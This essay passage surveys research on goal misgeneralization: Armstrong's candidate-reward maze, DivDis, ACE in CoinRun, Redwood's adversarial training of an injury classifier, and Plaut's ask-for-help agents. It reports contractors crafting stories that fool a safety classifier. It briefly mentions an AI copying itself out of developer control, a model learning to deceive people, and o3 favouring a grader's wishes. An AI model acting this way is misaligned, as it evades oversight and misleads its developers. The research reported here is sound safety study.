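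Armstrong extends the idea from rewards to labels, which he would treat as examples of the intended category instead of a definition of it. A classifier trained on dumbbells held by muscular arms could split what it learned into "metal with knobs" and "flexed arm". A picture of an arm alone would then score high on one part and low on the other, a sign that the classifier may be about to make a mistake. One reader replied that splitting the picture that way already takes a lot of human common sense. The classifier could just as well split it into "hand holding a handle", "knobs" and "forearm".

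### Red doors and red windows

An agent can act on several possible goals without planning for the worst case. Armstrong describes an agent that learned to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. The episode ended when it reached the door. The agent is now in a maze with a blue door and a red window. The training reward could have been for reaching a red door, any door or any red object.

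Suppose the agent gives "any door" a probability of 60 percent, "any red object" 30 percent and "a red door" 10 percent. The last possibility doesn't affect its choice, because this maze has no red door. If it has time, the agent should visit both the blue door and the red window, which gives it a 90 percent chance of the reward. If it has time for only one, it should choose the door, for an expected reward of 0.6. Asking somebody first would raise that to 0.9, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 of reward for the answer.

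Every training episode ended when the agent reached the object, so the agent can't tell whether the reward was for reaching it or for each turn spent beside it. If the episode continues after the agent has visited both the door and the window, only the second kind of reward still matters. With 100 turns left, the agent would spend them all by the door, the more likely target, if every turn were worth the same. But if the value of staying grows only with the square root of the time spent there, the agent does best to spend 80 turns at the door and 20 at the window.

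Armstrong concludes that Goodhart's law is not a great worry if an agent averages over its candidate rewards in this way, provided that the candidates are on comparable scales, the calculation includes any diminishing returns, and the true reward is among the candidates with a fair probability. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the designers wanted the agent to leave the building and the blue door opens into a cupboard, neither visit achieves anything, and the agent has no reason to ask about exits.

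### Training two rules to disagree

Armstrong wrote the list of candidates for the maze himself, whereas Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, have a network find the candidates. In their example, every training picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a classifier could sort the pictures by animal or background. They also have unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use the classifier, and some of these show cows on sand or camels on grass.

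The method, called DivDis, has two stages:

- Diversify. One network gets two or more output layers, called heads, each of which must classify all the labelled pictures correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, training makes the heads' answers as close to statistically independent as possible. It also keeps each head's mix of answers near an expected proportion, so that no head can simply answer "cow" every time.
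- Disambiguate. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. For two heads, one label can be enough.

Training measures the dependence between the two heads by mutual information, the number of bits one head's answer reveals about the other's. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. If both heads go by the background, each answer reveals the other completely, which is 1 bit. If one goes by the animal and the other by the background, they agree on half the pictures, and neither answer reveals anything about the other. If one goes by the background and the other always gives the opposite answer, each answer still reveals 1 bit, so reversing a copied rule doesn't reduce the measured dependence.

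Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, which trains networks under pressure to disagree, on a version of Waterbirds from which they had removed every training picture whose background didn't match the bird. Its accuracy in the worst group was 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for two networks trained without that pressure. With four labelled pictures from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128. It did less well on the standard CelebA test of hair colour, with 55.0 percent in the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1 percent, but only after people had tuned its settings using labels that identified each group.

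The independence target assumes a particular frequency of conflict cases. If only 10 percent of the unlabelled pictures show an animal on the wrong background, the animal rule and the background rule agree on 90 percent of them, and each rule's answer gives about 0.53 bits of information about the other's. Training then penalises the pair of rules it was meant to find. D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree*, trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on unfamiliar data. It works best if every unlabelled picture is a conflict case.

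Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the rate that suited each method. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement, which is disappointing for methods meant to cover many possibilities.

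### Smiling faces again

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, released the images of faces with "happy" or "sad" written on them as part of a benchmark for this problem. The benchmark also includes unlabelled images, and the mix rate is the share of these in which the word and the expression conflict. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. Two copies of a word classifier would score 75 percent on a balanced test, by getting every word and half the expressions right, so only scores above that count as progress.

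The benchmark doesn't treat the face as the correct answer, because somebody may have wanted a program that reads text, in which case classifying by the face would be wrong. A person's answer about one ambiguous image therefore selects a rule for all of them, which is a better use of the person's time than labelling that image alone.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works with lower mix rates, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The user sets a minimum mix rate, say 10 percent. With 1,000 unlabelled images and two heads, training finds the 50 images for which the first head is most likely to output "happy" and the second "sad", and makes both heads more confident in those outputs. It does the same for 50 images with the outputs reversed. The heads can still agree on the other 900.

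But if only 20 of the 1,000 images are real conflict cases, training forces the heads to disagree about 80 ordinary ones. Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets. With the minimum set to 10 percent, ACE did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10 percent, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With the minimum set to 50 percent, it did best at true rates of 50 percent and above and poorly below that. They also report competitive results on a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, a problem much like that of the robot that turns the kitchen camera to the wall.

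### One question about a coin

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues used a version of ACE on CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. The trained agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with training images and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

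A cautious version of the agent then pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. For another version, a person looked at a high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one that showed success. This agent then trained in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Human feedback | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves right at random | none | 55.50% |
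| Standard training | none | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | none | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the chosen goal | one choice between two images | 71.70% |

The agent's behaviour supports the figures. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent turned back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

The last agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, and its extra practice in the test levels makes the comparison with the standard agent uneven. A single bit of feedback could identify the right rule only because ACE had already narrowed the possible rules to two. If ten features had always accompanied the reward, finding the right one could take four yes-or-no answers, and more if the right rule combined several features. The 2023 paper described the algorithm as proprietary and didn't explain how it arrived at the two candidates. The 2025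 paper explains a version of it, but one for classifying images and text.

All these methods need the unlabelled data to include conflict cases. An agent that had explored only levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have found no case where reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end conflicted.

### Collecting hard cases

Some labelled datasets already contain a few conflict cases, so developers only need to find them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds them by disturbing the inputs of a fully trained network. The network classifies most pictures by a shared shortcut but has had to fit the exceptions one by one, so disturbing the exceptions changes its answers far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the pictures found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when the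 true groups are known.

If the data contain no conflict cases, people can try to make some. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes how Redwood Research tried to make conflict cases in 2022 for a category with much less obvious exceptions. Redwood wanted a language model to continue action stories without anyone getting hurt.

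Redwood first trained the model on amateur fiction, including about 4,300 stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. People then labelled its continuations by whether they described an injury. They followed an eight-page guide to difficult cases, under which injuries to vampires counted but injuries to zombies didn't. A classifier learned from these labels, and the system could then generate many continuations and use the ones the classifier rated safest. Early on, this led the model to write authors' notes, which are rarely violent.

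Next, contractors searched for injuries that the classifier rated as safe. They had tools that showed which words most influenced the rating and suggested replacements. Redwood trained the classifier on about 6,000 of their examples. The average time a contractor needed to find a new example rose from 13 minutes before this training to 26 minutes afterwards.

The training helped, but contractors could still beat the classifier in under half an hour. Some of the examples that still fooled it began as a gentle romance, briefly mentioned that somebody's eyes had exploded, and then continued like an advertisement. In another, a character sat in a fireplace and let the flames touch his flesh. The classifier scored several of these at about a 0.1 percent chance of violence.

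Such mistakes matter even if they are rare, because a system that picks the lowest-rated of many continuations selects for them.

Redwood didn't conclude that the approach was hopeless. It had retrained the classifier only four times, and smaller, more frequent rounds might have worked better. Its instructions had also encouraged contractors to submit borderline injuries instead of obvious ones. Some failures came from misinterpreting the story. In one, a crate would crush a character's legs if a timer ran out, and the classifier failed to detect the implied injury when it did. A current model would probably get that right, but it could still have other exploitable mistakes.

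### Training on a wider range

*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes that developers choose hard cases by how they differ from existing ones. If a network has learned to recognise forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is unfamiliar in one important respect, even if its material, shape and lighting are ordinary. Developers can decide what they want the answer to be for such borderline cases, then add them. They can also vary features that shouldn't matter, such as surface patterns.

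For a language model, the borderline cases would include decisions it doesn't face as a chatbot, such as what to do if a user argues persuasively that it should copy itself out of its developer's control. The post suggests generating many versions of such decisions, with different details and lengths, and mixing a small proportion into ordinary training. It also warns that this could fail if it conflicts with the rest of training. For example, if most of a model's training has taught it to seek power, it might examine a few lessons about being a helpful assistant and decide that they were mistaken.

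More variety in the training data can lower accuracy on some inputs, even when the task is simple. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, replacing more and more of the ordinary examples with ones that contained misleading correlations. Accuracy improved on kinds of misleading correlation absent from the fine-tuning data, but fell on ordinary images. One possible reason is that the models had also been using shortcuts on ordinary images, where they usually give the right answer.

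The improvement on unseen kinds is encouraging, because hard cases would be of limited use if each one helped only with that case. But the unseen kinds came from the same collection as the others. Developers who rely on this approach are assuming that the conflicts a system will face resemble ones that somebody has thought of or found by searching.

### Asking for help

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut doubts that training can ever cover everything, partly because the world keeps changing. Suppose a coffee-making robot trained on empty worktops now finds a vase in its way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Unlike the agent in the maze, the robot can't satisfy every candidate goal, because it can't both break the vase and leave it whole. More intelligence wouldn't resolve this without more information about what people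 want, and people can't supervise every robot all the time. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations themselves, then ask for help or do something safe until help comes.

Plaut and collaborators tried this in CoinRun with moved coins. At any step, the agent could hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and the aim was to get more coins with fewer requests. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at the start of randomly chosen levels. Plaut suggests this is because moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

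Two simple rules did best: asking for help when the agent has no strong preference for any action, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1 percent, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has about a 39 percent chance of asking for help, but one that spends 500 steps jumping against a wall will almost certainly ask. The fixed-probability rule works because agents with the wrong goal get stuck, and being stuck in CoinRun does no harm. Plaut notes that it wouldn't help if reaching the wrong goal were immediately harmful.

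Language models can also stop when they are unsure. In another experiment, Plaut and collaborators gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that quitting was allowed raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't include a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what raised safety.

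Plaut's work also includes two theorems. In the first, some mistakes are irreversible, but the agent can ask a mentor what to do. Its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of requests can both shrink towards zero over time. In the second, the agent has no mentor but can always choose a safe action worth 0. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 in a familiar situation, and this value falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from that situation. Acting normally is then worth at least 0 within half a unit. The agent can explore cautiously from there, and its average shortfall from the best possible policy also shrinks towards zero.

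Both theorems assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, and that similar situations call for similar actions. These assumptions are hard to meet in CoinRun, where moving the coin leaves a level nearly the same by most measures but changes the right action. The agent will not ask for help in a conflict case that looks familiar.

An agent with bad goals might also avoid asking. Plaut replies that the method is meant for training agents, not for catching bad ones afterwards. If training leaves an agent unsure of its objective, it has a reason to ask, as the agent in the maze did.

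### Changing what the network represents

Developers can also try to influence which features a network uses, instead of choosing among rules after it has learned them. One way is to train a generative classifier, which has to model the whole input. Another is to tell a model that an exploit is permitted, which changes what it learns from using the exploit. More directly, developers can train a network to have similar activations for things people judge to be similar, or remove the direction in its activations that represents an unwanted feature during fine-tuning.

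Removing an unwanted feature could work in the imaginary model with two activations, one for truth and a larger one for following instructions. If developers set the second activation to zero during training, a probe can fit the labels only by using the first. But they must know that instruction-following is the problem and where the model represents it, and in a real network, traces of it may remain in other activations. Matching human similarity judgements doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted feature, but it helps only with conflicts that those judgements reflect. It might not help a model tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, for example, because people might well judge pictures of the two to be similar.

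Daniels and colleagues think work on understanding and shaping representations shows some promise but is still far from reliably predicting what networks do out of distribution. *Broadening the training set for alignment* predicts that varied examples would themselves produce richer representations of goals and values, though its evidence comes mostly from other domains.

### Armstrong's 2026 programme

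In 2026, Armstrong proposed combining several of these abilities in one research programme. An AI would first recognise that a situation is outside the range of situations its values came from. It would then work out which values and concepts are relevant, so that it could ask a person a useful question. Over time it would need less help, until it could extend those values correctly by itself.

New situations arise constantly, but most don't affect values, so the AI has to recognise the ones that do. A car in a new colour doesn't change how one should drive near it, while a slightly moved coin changes what a CoinRun agent should do. Diversification suggests one way to tell these apart: a new situation matters if rules that all fit the training data recommend different actions in it. This test is only as good as the set of rules, which is the same problem as with the cupboard behind the blue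 door.

Armstrong doesn't expect larger models and more data to produce this ability reliably. When people patch a model's failures, he argues, the model benefits from human judgement without acquiring it. He grants that enough corrections might eventually teach a model to generalise well, but sees no reason to be confident of this, or to expect it before the model learns to deceive people. Even if a model learned to work out what people would want, it might not adopt this as its goal. He therefore wants developers to build the ability into an AI's goals from the start.

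Armstrong has not published all the details of how he would do this, so his approach is hard to assess. One reader asked whether he meant training models on records of people reasoning about new moral problems. Armstrong answered that such records would help, but that people notice something is wrong before they reason in words, and he wants to reproduce that step. He is cautious about publishing because a better ability to extend values would probably improve an AI's other abilities too. He prefers to develop this ability early, in weaker systems, and leans towards doing so in a company that can keep the work private.

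Some readers think that capable models won't have the problem. One argued that an AI able to do scientific research must be able to notice when its concepts break down and compare rival hypotheses. In CoinRun, it would see that "get the coin" and "go right" fit its experience equally well, and then test both or ask somebody. The reader argued that an AI that couldn't do this would be bad at science and therefore much less dangerous.

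The CoinRun agents had no concept of a designer whose intentions they might have misread, whereas current language models can discuss such intentions at length. This is a good objection to treating the agents as a model of more advanced AI. Armstrong's programme doesn't depend on models remaining bad at generalising, and he considers the work more urgent if they are learning to do it well.

But an AI can compare hypotheses about what people want without caring which is true. In the experiment with invented documents, the late version of o3 already adjusted its behaviour to evidence about what other parties wanted, but it mostly followed the grader's wishes.
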